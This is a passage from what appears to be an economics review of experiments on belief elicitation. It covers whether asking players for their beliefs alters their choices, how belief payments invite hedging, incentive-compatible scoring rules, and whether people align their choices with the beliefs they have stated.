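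### Does a conflict between impulse and judgement explain the pattern?

Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that asking for beliefs changes play only when impulse and judgement disagree, and their own results fit this. Their row player is automatically drawn to the large prize of 19. If she considers the column player's position, she sees that a column player who expects her to play up will avoid left. Neither their column player nor Nyarko and Schotter's players had a large prize to distract them. In Croson's prisoner's dilemma, where asking did change play, both players could be drawn to the high and equal payoff from cooperating.

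Rutström and Wilcox arrived at this idea after comparing the results of these three games, so it was bound to fit them. The pull also differs between the games. In matching pennies it is the size of a prize. In the prisoner's dilemma, they set the appeal of a high and equal payoff against the temptation to defect and the regret of being cheated. Because there are feelings on both sides, one could find a conflict there whether or not asking for beliefs had changed anything.

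Friedman and Ward's result is the best support from outside the original three games, because they collected their data later and again only the player with unequal payoffs changed how they played. But their games closely resemble Rutström and Wilcox's, so the result mainly confirms that unequal payoffs matter in matching pennies, without showing that an automatic pull is the reason. Row players' lower best-response rate suggests that they also had a harder decision, and any encouragement to think may help more with hard decisions than easy ones.

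Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's findings are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. If people attend to the opponent's incentives when they state beliefs but neglect them when they choose, impulse and judgement should often disagree. Under the conjecture, asking should then have clear effects in at least some of the 14 games, yet the effects were mostly insignificant. A defender of the conjecture could reply that neglecting the opponent doesn't always create a strong pull towards one action, but would have to identify the games where it does without first looking at where asking had an effect.

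A box-choosing experiment that Wolff and Folli mention raises a similar problem. In it, 360 people tried to avoid picking the same box as their partner. Some answered belief questions before each game, some after each game, and others in a separate block at the end. Wolff and Folli mention seeing no systematic differences, but only to explain why they combined the data. Every box carried the same prize, so the conjecture predicts no effect if only prizes can create an automatic pull. If an eye-catching label can too, the timing of the question should have mattered, because the labels did attract people: in 15 of the 24 sets of boxes, choices differed significantly from an even spread.

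In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi and colleagues (2024) had 302 participants play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with one partner, either for exactly eight rounds or with a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round. Participants then started again with a new partner. In each round, each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the other 22. Participants played four of these repeated games before they heard about belief questions. From the fifth game onwards, they stated in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, and their answers affected their chance of winning a bonus.

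In the version with an uncertain end, first-round cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher after the questions began. But cooperation was already rising with experience, and after adjusting for that, the estimated effect of asking was 2 points (approximate 95% confidence interval −3 to 7). In the eight-round version, it was half a point (−5 to 6). The fall of more than 20 points in Croson's prisoner's dilemma is far outside both intervals.

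However, everyone answered the questions from the fifth repeated game onwards, so the estimates depend on how well the adjustment captures the effect of experience. In a 2021 working paper on the experiment, Aoyagi and colleagues explain that they delayed the questions because asking at the outset might change how people approached the game. By the fifth repeated game, many participants may have already resolved any conflict between impulse and judgement. Repetition also makes cooperation more sensible, because a partner can punish defection in later rounds, so thinking harder need not lead people to defect. The result is reassuring for experimenters who question experienced players, but it is weak evidence about first-time players.

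Hoffmann's comparison of 20 games also suggests that the type of game matters. But the conjecture still needs a measure of the automatic pull that doesn't depend on the effect it is supposed to explain. An experimenter could get one by making a separate group choose within a few seconds and comparing their choices with those of people who had plenty of time. If the conjecture is right, asking for beliefs should change play most in the games where the two groups differ most, and the experimenter could identify those games before anyone answered a belief question.

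## Can paying for accurate beliefs distort the choice?

Paying a player for accurate beliefs can change her choice by making her think, or by making a different choice more profitable once the belief payment is counted. Gächter and Renner compared paid with unpaid belief questions, but this comparison can't fully separate the two effects, since payment may also prompt thought. A sharper test is to ask everyone the same paid question and vary only whether the payment for the belief can make up for a bad result from the choice, or the reverse.

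### How hedging works

Suppose a player can trust a partner or take a safe option that pays 4. Trusting pays 10 if the partner is kind and nothing if he is unkind. She thinks he is 60% likely to be kind. She also dislikes risk. Her utility is the square root of the money she receives, so going from 0 to 4 matters as much to her as going from 4 to 16.

Without a belief question, the safe option gives her a utility of √4 = 2.00. Trusting gives her 0.6 × √10 = 1.90 on average, so she plays safe. Now suppose the experimenter also pays 10 for a correct guess about whether the partner is kind.

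| Choice and guess | Total if kind | Total if unkind | Average utility if both tasks pay | Average utility if one task pays at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, "kind" | 14 | 4 | 3.05 | 1.95 |
| Safe, "unkind" | 4 | 14 | 2.70 | 1.63 |
| Trust, "kind" | 20 | 0 | 2.68 | 1.90 |
| Trust, "unkind" | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 |

When both tasks pay, her best plan is to trust and guess "unkind", which guarantees her 10. The question has changed her choice, and her guess is the opposite of what she believes. An experimenter might conclude that she trusts people she expects to let her down, perhaps out of generosity, when she is only protecting her earnings. A player who cared only about average earnings would not do this, because trusting and guessing "kind" earns 12 on average.

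Keeping the payment for beliefs small, as Fischbacher and Gächter did, may not prevent it from distorting the choice. Even if a correct guess pays only 1, trusting and guessing "unkind" gives this player an expected utility of 2.30, compared with 2.14 for playing safe and guessing "kind". Square-root utility exaggerates the problem, because it makes the first unit of money very valuable to someone who would otherwise earn nothing.

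A better solution is to toss a coin at the end and pay for either the choice or the guess. The player never receives both payments, so she can't use one to insure against a loss on the other. The last column of the table shows that she goes back to playing safe and guesses "kind", which is what she believes. The experimenter can double both payments to keep the average stakes the same.

### When do people hedge?

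Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, compared the two ways of paying. They began with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If she defects, both players earn 10 units. If she cooperates, the second mover can either cooperate, which earns them 14 each, or defect, which earns him 17 and her 7. A first mover who cares only about her average earnings should cooperate if she thinks he is at least 43% likely to cooperate too.

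Sixty people took part in groups of ten. Each chose what to do as second mover, guessed how many of the other nine had cooperated in that role, and then chose as first mover. Half earned money for both the game and the guess. For the other half, a random draw decided whether the game or the guess was paid, and each unit was worth twice as much.

If people hedged, those who earned money for both tasks should have cooperated more often as first movers than the other group, or stated lower guesses when they cooperated. They did neither. Sixteen of the 30 people paid for both tasks cooperated, and their average guess was 6.13. In the other group, 17 of the 30 cooperated, and their average guess was 6.18.

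With so few people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect on cooperation runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 22, so these totals alone can't rule out substantial hedging. The individual answers are more reassuring, because nobody who earned money for both tasks cooperated while stating a guess too low to justify it, and nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards.

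In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, the 2008 working paper that preceded the article, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues also presented the same payoffs as a financial investment and again found no hedging. They concluded at the time that hedging was not a serious concern. But people with ordinary risk aversion had little to gain from hedging in the prisoner's dilemma, so for the 2010 article they added a game in which the opportunity to hedge was hard to miss.

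In this game, two players each choose X or Y and earn money only if their choices differ. The one who chose X then gets 16 and the one who chose Y gets 14. Each player also guesses the other's choice and says how sure she is. A guess made with full certainty pays 15 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A player who chooses X and guesses X with full certainty therefore earns 15 or 16 whatever the other does. If she instead chooses Y and makes the same guess, she earns 29 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong.

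| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 74 |
| Chose and confidently guessed the same letter | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained in the questionnaire how to hedge | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |
| Did both | 11 (27.5%) | 0 |

The difference in behaviour is only borderline significant (p = 0.058 with Fisher's exact test), because people can also pick the same letter twice by chance or through confusion. The questionnaires make the case for hedging much stronger, because more than a quarter of the people who could hedge did so and explained why.

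The payment for beliefs also affected people who did not hedge, by changing what they expected others to do. Some participants expected others to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed X in the hope of earning 29. In this game, their choices of Y would partly cancel out the hedgers' choices of X, so an experimenter who only counted the choices of X and Y could miss both effects.

Small details of the guessing task also mattered. When Blanco and colleagues asked participants for a guess but not how certain they were, behaviour hardly differed between the two ways of paying, although participants still explained how to hedge. When they then added a safe guess with a fixed payment, hedging almost disappeared, even though it would have served risk-averse players better. People may stop looking for ways to hedge once they have found an easy way to avoid risk.

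Random payment did not remove every hedge-like choice. Four participants who understood the rules, and six more in other versions, deliberately chose and guessed the same letter so that they would be right in exactly one task. Suppose such a player thinks the other is 60% likely to choose X. Choosing Y and guessing X gives her a 60% chance of earning something, while choosing and guessing X gives her a 50% chance whatever the other player does. She may prefer the 50% because she doesn't trust her estimate of 60%. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

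Another precaution is to ask about a whole group of people instead of the player's own partner, which weakens the link between the two payments. Asking about a single stranger may not help, because if the player thinks people are either all kind or all unkind, a bet on the stranger insures her just as well as a bet on her partner.

### When people predict their own success

Random payment works in the trust example because the player's choice doesn't affect whether the partner is kind. But experimenters also ask people how confident they are in their own answers, and then a person can change the event she is predicting by giving a different answer.

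Suppose a student has to choose between answers A, B, C and D. She knows that D is wrong and thinks the other three are equally likely. A correct answer pays $5. The experimenter then asks how likely her answer is to be right and pays up to $10 for accuracy under the quadratic scoring rule. A coin toss decides whether she earns money for the answer or for the belief.

| Average payment | She picks A and reports one third | She picks D and reports zero |
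|---|---|---|
| From the answer | $1.67 | $0 |
| From the belief, quadratic rule | $7.78 | $10.00 |
| After the coin toss | $4.72 | $5.00 |

She earns more by giving an answer she knows is wrong and then honestly reporting no confidence in it. Unlike hedging, this raises her average earnings and would appeal to someone who doesn't mind risk. The quadratic rule creates this incentive because it pays more for certainty, including certainty of being wrong.

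The experimenter could solve the problem here by raising the prize for a correct answer to $10, since A would then earn $5.56 on average and D still $5.00. Another solution is to pay for the belief with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, named after its inventors, which works like Healy's list of choices. The student reports a probability *r*, and a computer draws a number *z* between 0 and 1. If *z* is larger than *r*, she wins $10 with probability *z*. Otherwise she wins $10 if her answer is right. If the true probability in her mind is *q* and she reports it honestly, her chance of winning is

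*q* × *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = (1 + *q*²)/2.

This chance rises with *q*, from 50% when she knows she is wrong to 56% when she picks A. Her best answer now increases both payments.

### Which questions leave the incentives alone?

Pęski and Stewart worked out when an experimenter can pay for truthful beliefs without distorting the choice. They call a question incentivizable if some payment rule meets two conditions for every belief a person might hold. A truthful report must be the only one that maximises her average payment, and adding the question must not change which choices are best for her.

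To state their result, let *u*(*a*, θ) be the payoff from choice *a* when the truth is θ. A belief question asks for the average value that a person expects some quantity *X*(*a*, θ) to take. If *X* is 1 when her answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, for example, this average is her probability of being right. Pęski and Stewart proved that a question is incentivizable whenever

*X*(*a*, θ) = γ(*a*) × [*u*(*a*, θ) + *d*(θ)] + κ(*a*),

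with γ(*a*) different from zero. The numbers γ(*a*) and κ(*a*) only rescale the answer, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Apart from this rescaling, the question must ask about the payoff itself plus a term *d*(θ) that depends on the truth but not on the choice. They call this condition alignment.

Alignment is enough to make a question incentivizable because the experimenter can undo the rescaling and then use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which pays more on average when the person expects a higher *u* + *d*. She expects the same *d* whatever she chooses, so the choice with the highest expected *u* + *d* also has the highest expected *u*. Questions that don't depend on the choice are incentivizable too.

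| Question | Incentivizable? |
|---|---|
| What will your partner do, when you both move at once? | Yes, because the answer doesn't depend on your choice |
| How much do you expect to earn from your choice? | Yes, because it asks about the payoff itself |
| How much more would the best choice in hindsight have earned? | Yes, because the best possible payoff depends only on the truth |
| How likely is your answer to one multiple-choice question to be right? | Yes, if only the right answer earns money |
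| How much better will you score in the second half of a test than in the first? | Yes, if the payment for the belief is not too large |
| How likely is your test score to be above a certain mark? | No |
| How likely is your estimate to be within a certain distance of the truth? | No, if you lose money in proportion to the squared error |
| How likely is your choice to be the best one in hindsight? | Not in general, for example not when near misses also earn money |

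Most questions in the experiments described so far were about a partner's simultaneous move, so random payment is enough to protect incentives in a one-shot game. Repeated games are more complicated, because a partner may react to what the player did earlier. Pęski and Stewart also point to Nyarko and Schotter's concern that two players who earn money for predicting each other may settle into a predictable pattern of play.

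Asking about the chance of reaching a certain mark fails because the answers with the highest expected score may not give the best chance of reaching that mark. In an extreme example, a test contains the same question four times, with four possible answers, and the experimenter asks how likely the student is to get at least one right. She thinks her best answer is 40% likely to be right. If she gives it all four times, she expects to get 1.6 right but has only a 40% chance of getting any right. If she gives a different answer each time, she is certain to get exactly one right. A payment that rises with her confidence therefore pays her more for the answers with the lower expected score.

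Estimates raise a similar difficulty, because the best guess depends on how accuracy is measured. If someone thinks a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 100, guessing 50 minimises her expected squared error but gives her no chance of being within 10 of the truth. Guessing 0 gives her an even chance.

No payment rule can fix these questions. Suppose two choices are tied for best at some belief. If the payment for the belief is even slightly higher after one of them, it breaks the tie and distorts the choice at nearby beliefs. The two payments must therefore be equal wherever the two choices are tied for best, which is usually possible only if the question is aligned with the payoff for that pair. In a multiple-choice question with four or more answers, any two answers can be tied for best, and Pęski and Stewart proved that the belief question must then be aligned across all the answers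 at once. When the options are estimates along a line, only neighbouring estimates can be tied for best, so more belief questions qualify. The tie argument is weak when there are only two or three possible truths, but then the experimenter can simply ask for the person's whole belief.

It is less clear whether people exploit these incentives. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund in which people added up numbers in groups of four and earned a bonus for guessing their own rank correctly. When only the best of the four earned money for the sums, a person with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose, guess that she came last and collect the bonus, provided she knew about it while she was still working. Other theorists have described the same problem for students who predict whether they will pass a test. These arguments show only that people could profit this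 way. In Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment, participants ignored a non-obvious way to reduce their risk.

The mathematics also covers only incentives, not the psychological effects of being asked. In Croson's prisoner's dilemma, people who answered an unpaid question about their beliefs cooperated less, even though the question did not change their incentives.

### Asking about the options not taken

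Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, suggest that an experimenter who needs one of the problematic answers ask about every option the person could have chosen. Suppose she chooses between earning a fixed amount for each correct sum and entering a tournament that pays only the winner, and the experimenter wants to know how likely she thinks she is to earn at least $10. If her opponents are very good, she can be almost certain of earning less than $10 by entering the tournament, and a quadratic payment would reward her for this certainty.

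Chen and colleagues would ask a participant how likely she would be to earn $10 under the fixed rate and how likely in the tournament. They would score both answers, whichever option she chose. Her choice then doesn't affect her payment for her beliefs, so she can't raise that payment by choosing badly. This method, the counterfactual scoring rule, works for any question and any payoffs.

Its cost is the number of questions, although some shortcuts exist. Suppose a person guesses a number *a* and the experimenter wants to know what squared error she expects. There may be a hundred possible guesses, but

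expected squared error = *a*² − 2*a* × (expected truth) + (expected square of the truth).

Two questions, one about the expected value of the truth and one about the expected value of its square, are therefore enough for every guess. Chen and colleagues generalise this idea into a condition called joint alignment, which a set of questions can satisfy as a whole even if some of them would fail it on their own.

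The shortcut requires fewer questions but may make them harder, since few people can readily estimate the average of a square. A participant who knows that the counterfactual questions will ask her to assess every option may also compare the options more carefully before choosing. A method that removes the financial distortion could therefore increase the psychological one.

### Do people respond to the payments as intended?

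Experimenters often pay for beliefs with a chance of winning a fixed prize, to keep risk aversion from affecting the answers. Pęski and Stewart assume payments of this kind. In the binarized scoring rule, a popular version, the quadratic scoring formula sets the chance of winning instead of the amount of money. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

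In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule. They told participants the probability that a computer had selected a red urn and then asked them how likely red was, so the honest answer was the number they had just heard. A participant who heard 80% and reported it had a 96% chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. If she reported 70% instead, her chance fell to 91% if the urn was red but rose to 51% if it was blue, which lowered her overall chance by only one percentage point, to 83%.

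Participants who saw these chances on the screen gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who learned only that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and those who saw the chances tended to move their reports towards 50%. Another group learned about the chances gradually from feedback, and their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Confusion about the task can't explain this pattern, because the task was the same in every group.

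Danz and colleagues then reran Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment, in which people choose between a fixed rate per sum and a tournament. At the end, they asked participants for their beliefs about their rank. Without the detailed chances, men rated their probability of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Women were 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and adjusting for stated beliefs reduced this gap to 15 points. When participants saw the detailed chances, the gap in confidence was only 4 points. The gap in entry was 36 points before adjusting for beliefs and 38 afterwards.

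An experimenter who saw only the version with detailed chances might therefore conclude that confidence has nothing to do with why fewer women enter. This evidence is weaker than the urn results because the two groups had only 74 and 68 participants and, given the reported standard errors, the difference between the 15-point and 4-point confidence gaps could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16).

So far, the most accurate reports have come from people who knew that honesty would give them the best chance but did not see the numbers. Danz and colleagues offered these 60 participants the details at the end, and one asked for them. The researchers are uneasy about hiding incentives, and found that a short verbal description of the rule did almost as well, with 24.5% false reports. When a choice comes before the belief question, only an incentivizable question allows the experimenter to promise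 truthfully that participants will earn the most by making the best choice and reporting honestly.

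## Do people change their choices to fit the beliefs they have stated?

Suppose a player in a public goods game would have given 8 tokens, but is first asked to predict what the others will give. She predicts 12 and, because of that prediction, gives 10. She has moved her choice towards her stated belief, although she learned nothing new about the others by stating it. In a one-shot game, being paid for an accurate prediction also gives her no reason to contribute more. If many people behave like her, experiments that ask for beliefs first will overstate how well beliefs predict behaviour.

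### Why a stated number might pull on a choice

One possible cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. A player who has written that others will be generous may feel uneasy about giving little herself, which she can fix by giving more. She may also want to look consistent, to other people or to herself.

The number may instead act as an anchor. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a random number and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher. People's estimates then leaned towards the random number. A player with a 12 on her screen might lean towards it in the same way, even if she doesn't care about consistency.

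These explanations make different predictions. An anchor should affect the choice even if somebody else supplied the number. The effect of wanting to impress others should fade when nobody can see the answers, but the effect of dissonance should not.

The experimental support for dissonance is weaker than you might expect from its fame. In one standard test, people write an essay against their own opinion. If dissonance theory is right, those who feel free to refuse should then move their opinion further towards the essay than those who don't. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test across several laboratories and did not find that free choice had this effect. Their result doesn't rule out choice alignment, because they studied opinions that follow an action, not actions that follow a stated opinion.

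In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) propose that people want to look consistent because it makes them appear competent. In their model, some people know which of two options suits them, while others are unsure and get an imperfect hint before each of two choices. Only an unsure person would want to switch. If her second hint contradicts the first, she can switch and reveal that she is unsure, or repeat her first choice and look like someone who knows.

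Let *l* be the probability, given both hints, that her first choice was right. Switching raises her chance of being right by 1 − 2*l*. Suppose a share *s* of people know what suits them, and looking like one of them is worth *v* times as much to her as choosing correctly. She then repeats her first choice whenever

*s* × *v* ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

If the first hint is right 60% of the time, the second is right 70% of the time, and the two conflict, the chance that her first choice is right (*l*) is 39%. Switching would therefore make her 22 percentage points more likely to be right. If half of all people are sure, she sticks with her first choice when looking sure is worth at least 43% as much to her as being right. The closer *l* is to 50%, the less she needs to value looking sure in order to stick. In the model, people therefore stand by an earlier answer most readily when they have little idea what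 is right, which is true of many players in an unfamiliar game.

### What happens after people commit themselves

Falk and Zimmermann first tested whether other people reward consistency. In their experiment, 64 people twice estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in a text of 1,966 letters, knowing that both texts contained the same number. Another 32 people each picked one of two estimators for a third, similar task, and earned more if the person they picked was accurate. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were, and 75% picked the one whose answers were closer together.

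The estimators seem to have expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among 72 people who did the same task without anyone choosing between them. People in that group whose answers were closer together were also more accurate. This link was not detectable among the estimators who hoped to be picked, presumably because the less able had learned to look consistent too. Falk and Zimmermann later published this work as *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), concluding that people act consistently because others value consistency.

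A player who answers a belief question usually has no such audience to persuade. Three other tests in the 2011 paper are closer to her situation, because nobody earned anything by being consistent. In each test, some people made a statement before the answer or decision that the researchers were studying, and others did not.

| Earlier statement | Later answer or decision | Without the statement | With the statement |
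|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the peas in a bowl | Final estimate within 300 of a helpful figure | 54% | 28% |
| How much one would give to charity out of €15 | Average real donation out of €15 | €7.63 | €5.38 |
| Whether everybody deserves a second chance | Agreement that a murderer should never leave prison | 92% | 68% |

In the first test, 28 people wrote down an estimate of the number of peas in a bowl, and the experimenter took note of it. They then learned that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average, and they could revise their estimate. Another 26 people looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing until they had seen this average. The bowl held 3,000 peas, and the earlier group's average was at least as close to that as 23 of the 28 first estimates. But the people who had already written down an estimate revised it too little, and their final estimates were on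 average 512 peas further from the correct number than those of the other group.

Falk and Zimmermann considered whether writing down an estimate had simply made people try harder and trust their own judgement more. They rejected this because extra effort should have made the final answers better. But people who wrote nothing may never have formed an estimate of their own, so they could copy 2,615 without weighing it against anything. Writing an estimate would then have created an opinion, which people may have given too much weight even if they had no wish to be consistent. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) again found that writing down a first estimate makes final beliefs less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently. If they are right, the effect doesn't require an audience, so it could also occur when people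 type their beliefs into a computer in private.

The donation test is the only one of the three in which people gave up real money. All 64 participants filled in a questionnaire, which included the hypothetical question about €15 for half of them. Everyone then received €15 and decided how much to donate. Those who had answered the question gave about 29% less than the others, and two thirds of them gave exactly the amount they had named. The difference between the two groups is the better evidence that answering the question changed donations (p < 0.03). The exact matches prove little on their own, since people with settled views would have given the amount they named anyway.

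Falk and Zimmermann had expected people to exaggerate how much they would donate when asked hypothetically. Participants instead named only €4.27 on average, perhaps because the real decision came with a list of well-known charities and the hypothetical one did not. This low average makes it more convincing that people adjusted their donations to match what they had said. People who were asked the hypothetical question first donated less, whereas a question that merely reminded them of good causes would probably have raised donations. But they also had longer to think about what else they could do with the money, which could also have lowered their donations.

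The survey about the murderer has the same weakness. Of the 47 people who were first asked whether everybody deserves a second chance, 26 agreed. The later fall in support for lifelong imprisonment should come from those 26 if consistency explains it, but could come from all 47 if the first question brought the case for mercy to mind. Falk and Zimmermann (2013) compared only the totals in *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior*, which reports systematic shifts of this kind in three surveys.

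In all these tests, the earlier and later answers concern nearly the same thing, such as one bowl of peas or one person's donation, but a belief question asks about other people. Someone who predicts that the others will give 12 and then gives nothing hasn't contradicted herself, and if she cares only about her own earnings, giving nothing is her best choice. She can change her choice to fit her belief only if she thinks a particular choice fits it. In a public goods game, that may be giving what the others give. In matching pennies, it is the best response, which a player can't move towards unless she can work out what it is.

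### What alignment would do to the data

A small model shows what to look for. It is an illustration and not an estimate from any experiment. A conditional cooperator would like to give what she really expects the others to give, her latent belief *b*. She also dislikes departing from her stated belief *r*. Suppose she chooses the gift *g* that minimises

(*g* − *b*)² + *k*(*g* − *r*)²,

where *k* is the strength of the pull towards consistency. Her gift is then

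*g* = (*b* + *kr*)/(1 + *k*).

With *b* = 8, *r* = 12 and *k* = 0.5, she gives (8 + 6)/1.5 = 9.33 tokens. If *k* is zero, she ignores what she said and gives 8. If *k* is very large, she gives almost 12.

Now take another player who also expects 8 but types 4. He gives (8 + 2)/1.5 = 6.67. The two players together give 16 tokens, just as they would have done if nobody had asked them. More generally, if a stated belief equals the latent belief plus an error *e*, then

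*g* = *b* + *e* × *k*/(1 + *k*).

When the errors in people's stated beliefs average zero, their effects on giving do too. If people adjust their gifts to fit those beliefs, individual gifts change but the average gift stays the same. The adjustment also brings each gift closer to the stated belief, which makes the two look more closely related.

Deliberation, by contrast, changes *b*. If thinking about the others leads the first player to expect 5 instead of 8, she gives 5, and another player may not make up the difference. The table compares the two effects, assuming that latent beliefs average 8 tokens, that latent beliefs and errors are unrelated, and that each has a standard deviation of 4 tokens. The calculations do not apply the limits of 0 and 20 tokens.

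| | Mean gift | Correlation between stated belief and gift |
|---|---|---|
| The question changes nothing | 8 | 0.71 |
| Alignment with *k* = 0.5 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Deliberation lowers every latent belief by 3 | 5 | 0.71 |

An experimenter who compares only average contributions could therefore miss alignment completely. Wilcox and Feltovich found no difference in average giving, and neither did Gächter and Renner when their belief question was unpaid. These results are evidence against a large deliberation effect in one direction, but they are hardly any evidence against alignment.

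If people align their choices with their stated beliefs, the mean choice can move when the errors in those statements are mostly in one direction. Suppose people who are unsure report a belief near the middle of the scale. A pessimist who expects 4 but reports 7 then gives 5, and a group of such pessimists gives more than it would have given unasked. When players choose between separate actions, the mean can move even if the errors cancel out. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a row player whose latent belief in green is 50% always chooses green, because her belief is above the 40% threshold. If she states 20% half the time and 80% the other half, and acts only on what she has stated, she chooses green half the time.

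Stated beliefs and choices can be strongly correlated even if people don't change their choices to fit what they said. If thinking about the question helps people report their beliefs more accurately, the smaller errors alone will raise the correlation.

The same ambiguity affects Friedman and Ward's evidence that latent beliefs are unstable. They found that choices moved with stated beliefs even when the change in belief was too small to alter the best response, which should not happen if the changes were only reporting errors. Under alignment, however, reporting errors do affect choices. A player whose latent belief stays at 8 would give 9.33 after typing 12 and 6.67 after typing 4. Friedman and Ward allow for random error in stated beliefs, but their argument works only if that error does not itself affect the choice.

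### Twenty games with and without belief questions

Hoffmann compared the choices and stated beliefs of people who could still change their choices when they stated their beliefs with those of people who could not. Of his 122 participants, 62 stated their beliefs on the same screen as their choices, and the other 60 were given surprise belief questions after all 20 games. To prevent hedging, he paid each person for choices in three randomly drawn games and for beliefs in three others.

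Thirteen of the games were dominance-solvable, meaning that a player can find the equilibrium by crossing out dominated actions, then any actions that become dominated as a result, and so on. An action that becomes dominated only after others are crossed out is called iteratively dominated.

| | Beliefs as a surprise afterwards | Beliefs with the choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium choices, all 20 games | 54.6% | 58.0% | 0.14 |
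| Equilibrium choices, 13 dominance-solvable games | 60.8% | 68.4% | below 0.01 |
| Dominated choices per person | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Iteratively dominated choices per person | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.63 |
| Choices that were best responses to stated beliefs, out of 20 | 9.9 | 12.2 | below 0.01 |

In Hoffmann's main regression, stating beliefs with the choice raised the chance of an equilibrium choice by 14 percentage points more in dominance-solvable games than in other games. The effect was 14 points lower in games with a symmetric alternative, an outcome outside the equilibrium that pays both players the same, than in games without one. In a simpler linear regression, these differences were 9 and 11 points, and only the second was significant at the 5% level. Hoffmann had predicted the first difference before looking at the data, but not the second, so the second needs testing on new data more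 than the first does.

When he looked at the games one at a time, choices differed significantly in only two of the 20, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the two was the game described earlier in which a payoff of 93 may tempt the column player. That fits the idea that asking for beliefs helps people see the game from the opponent's point of view. But if this were the general explanation, people who stated beliefs with their choices should have avoided iteratively dominated actions more often, and they hardly did.

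Hoffmann concluded that the extra thinking is simpler than he had expected and mainly helps people notice their own bad options. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Belief Elicitation Game Play* (2014), he called the fall in dominated choices a major reason for the rise in equilibrium play. Dominated choices fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per person, which is consistent with this explanation, but with a p-value of 0.12 the evidence is not strong.

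Stated beliefs did not differ significantly between the groups in any game. Hoffmann sorted them into broad categories by which of the opponent's actions, if any, a person thought clearly the most likely, so he could have missed moderate differences. But choices fitted the beliefs much better when people gave both together. Someone choosing at random would pick a best response to their stated beliefs in seven or eight of the 20 games. People who stated their beliefs afterwards beat that by just over two games, and people who stated them with the choice beat it by about four and a half. The fit was also better in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's data when people stated their beliefs first.

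### Revised beliefs, alignment or forgetting?

Hoffmann thinks the question led both groups to revise their beliefs. Having to predict the opponent made everyone look at the games more carefully, so both groups stated similar beliefs. But only people who had not yet chosen could act on what they noticed. The others had already chosen after a hastier look, so their choices fitted their revised beliefs less well. He also allows for the possibility that beliefs stayed the same but people gave them more weight because the experimenter had drawn attention to them.

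Alignment explains the main results equally well. Both groups looked at the same games and typed similar numbers, but only those who had not yet chosen could fit their choices to those numbers. In the illustrative model, Hoffmann observed the stated belief *r* and the choice in both groups, but never the underlying belief *b*. The question may have changed *b* (revised beliefs), or *k* may be above zero (alignment), and either can produce the same pattern in his data.

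The games with a symmetric alternative offer a hint. In this one, the row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 32, 29 | 26, 18 | 39, 39 |
| Bottom | 19, 28 | 45, 32 | 42, 19 |

The equilibrium is bottom and centre, while top and right give both players 39. If the column player states that she expects top, her best response is right, so fitting her choice to her belief takes her away from the equilibrium. Alignment could therefore explain less equilibrium play by column players. But a row player who expects right earns 42 from bottom and 39 from top, so fitting his choice to his belief takes him towards the equilibrium. If he picks top anyway, it is probably because the equal payoffs attract him, which fits Hoffmann's view that people who state beliefs look at the game more closely and notice such outcomes.

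Participants played two disguised versions of this game, one in each role. As the player with only two options, they chose the equal-payoff option 53% of the time when the request for their beliefs came as a surprise and 61% of the time when they stated their beliefs with the choice. The difference fits Hoffmann's explanation, but with about 60 choices in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

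Forgetting could account for part of the better fit. People in the surprise group stated their beliefs after all 20 choices, with no reminder of what they had chosen. Someone torn between two actions might choose one, later remember the other and state a belief that suited it. Hoffmann withheld the reminder to discourage people from adjusting their stated beliefs to justify their choices. He accepts that withholding it probably exaggerated the difference in fit, but doubts that this explains the whole difference.

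Forgetting can't explain the difference in equilibrium play, because the surprise group made its choices before it had anything to forget. But that difference is small compared with the difference in fit. In the dominance-solvable games, equilibrium play rose by 7.6 percentage points, or about one game per person, while best responses rose by 2.3 games. Some of the remaining gap may reflect forgetting, and some may come from choices that changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total, as alignment would predict.

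Unstable beliefs, which Wolff and Folli describe, could widen the gap too. Someone who states her belief and chooses on the same screen may use one belief for both, while someone who states her belief later may have formed a new one. The second person's choices would then fit her stated beliefs less well, even if she remembered every choice and didn't care about being consistent. Ex-post rationalisation may also have improved the fit for people who did both on one screen.

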